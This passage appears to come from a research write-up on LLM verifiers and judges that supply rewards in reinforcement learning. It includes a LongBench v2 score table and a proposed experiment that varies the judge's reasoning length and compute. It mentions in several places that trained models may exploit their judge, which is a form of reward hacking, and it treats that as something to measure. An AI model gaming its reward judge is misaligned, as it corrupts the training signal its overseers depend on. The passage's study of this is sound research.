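L is the verifier's average surprise per token, measured as negative log-probability. If a passage has an L of 4 on its own and 0.4 once the verifier has read the document and question, the reward is 0.9. The verifier writes no reasoning and gives no verdict. These are the overall scores on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts:

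| Verifier | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| 1.7B | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| 4B | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| 32B | 36.8 | 36.1 |

Replacing a 4B verifier with a 32B one raised the score by only about 0.6 points, although the larger verifier uses roughly eight times the computation per token. That gain could be noise, because when Yu and colleagues tested one trained 8B model with three random seeds, its score ranged from 35.8 to 37.8. A small verifier is probably enough because predicting a passage already in its context takes little reasoning. The reward for correct answers also limits how much a model can gain by raising its verifier score.

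### What a clean test would hold fixed

These tasks differ in how much the reward depends on the verifier's judgment. In creative writing, that judgment was the entire reward, with no correct answer to check against. The medical rubrics broke the judgment into small, explicit questions, and LongR combined a simple measurement with an exact check. Longer reasoning could help most where judging is hard and the reward depends on judgment alone, but exploitation is also most dangerous there.

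A clean test would train one judge once and vary only its generation limit while it supplies the reward. The model being trained, the prompts and the number of updates would stay the same, with several runs at each limit. Whether the judge and the model come from the same family should also stay fixed, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that this affects RL results. The number of verdicts should be tested separately. Raychev and colleagues found that voting over 5 or 16 verdicts modestly improved accuracy on fixed pairs, but they used only one verdict per ordering in training.

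Mathematics with the answer key hidden from the judge would be a good task, because the key could then score the trained model without a reference judge. Wang's experiment is close to this design and mainly lacks judges that reason at several lengths. A control run with the answer key as the reward is also necessary, because if the model cannot improve even with perfect rewards, as with Wang's 0.5B model, the experiment provides little evidence about the judges.

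The test should measure the judge's accuracy on the model's latest answers as well as on a fixed set, to show whether longer reasoning delays the model's exploitation of the judge. It should also count the judge's compute. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that generated text took 10.5 times as long in total as one that read a score from a model's internal state. The test should therefore compare a longer-reasoning judge with alternatives that use the same total compute, such as a larger judge that answers immediately or more rollouts.
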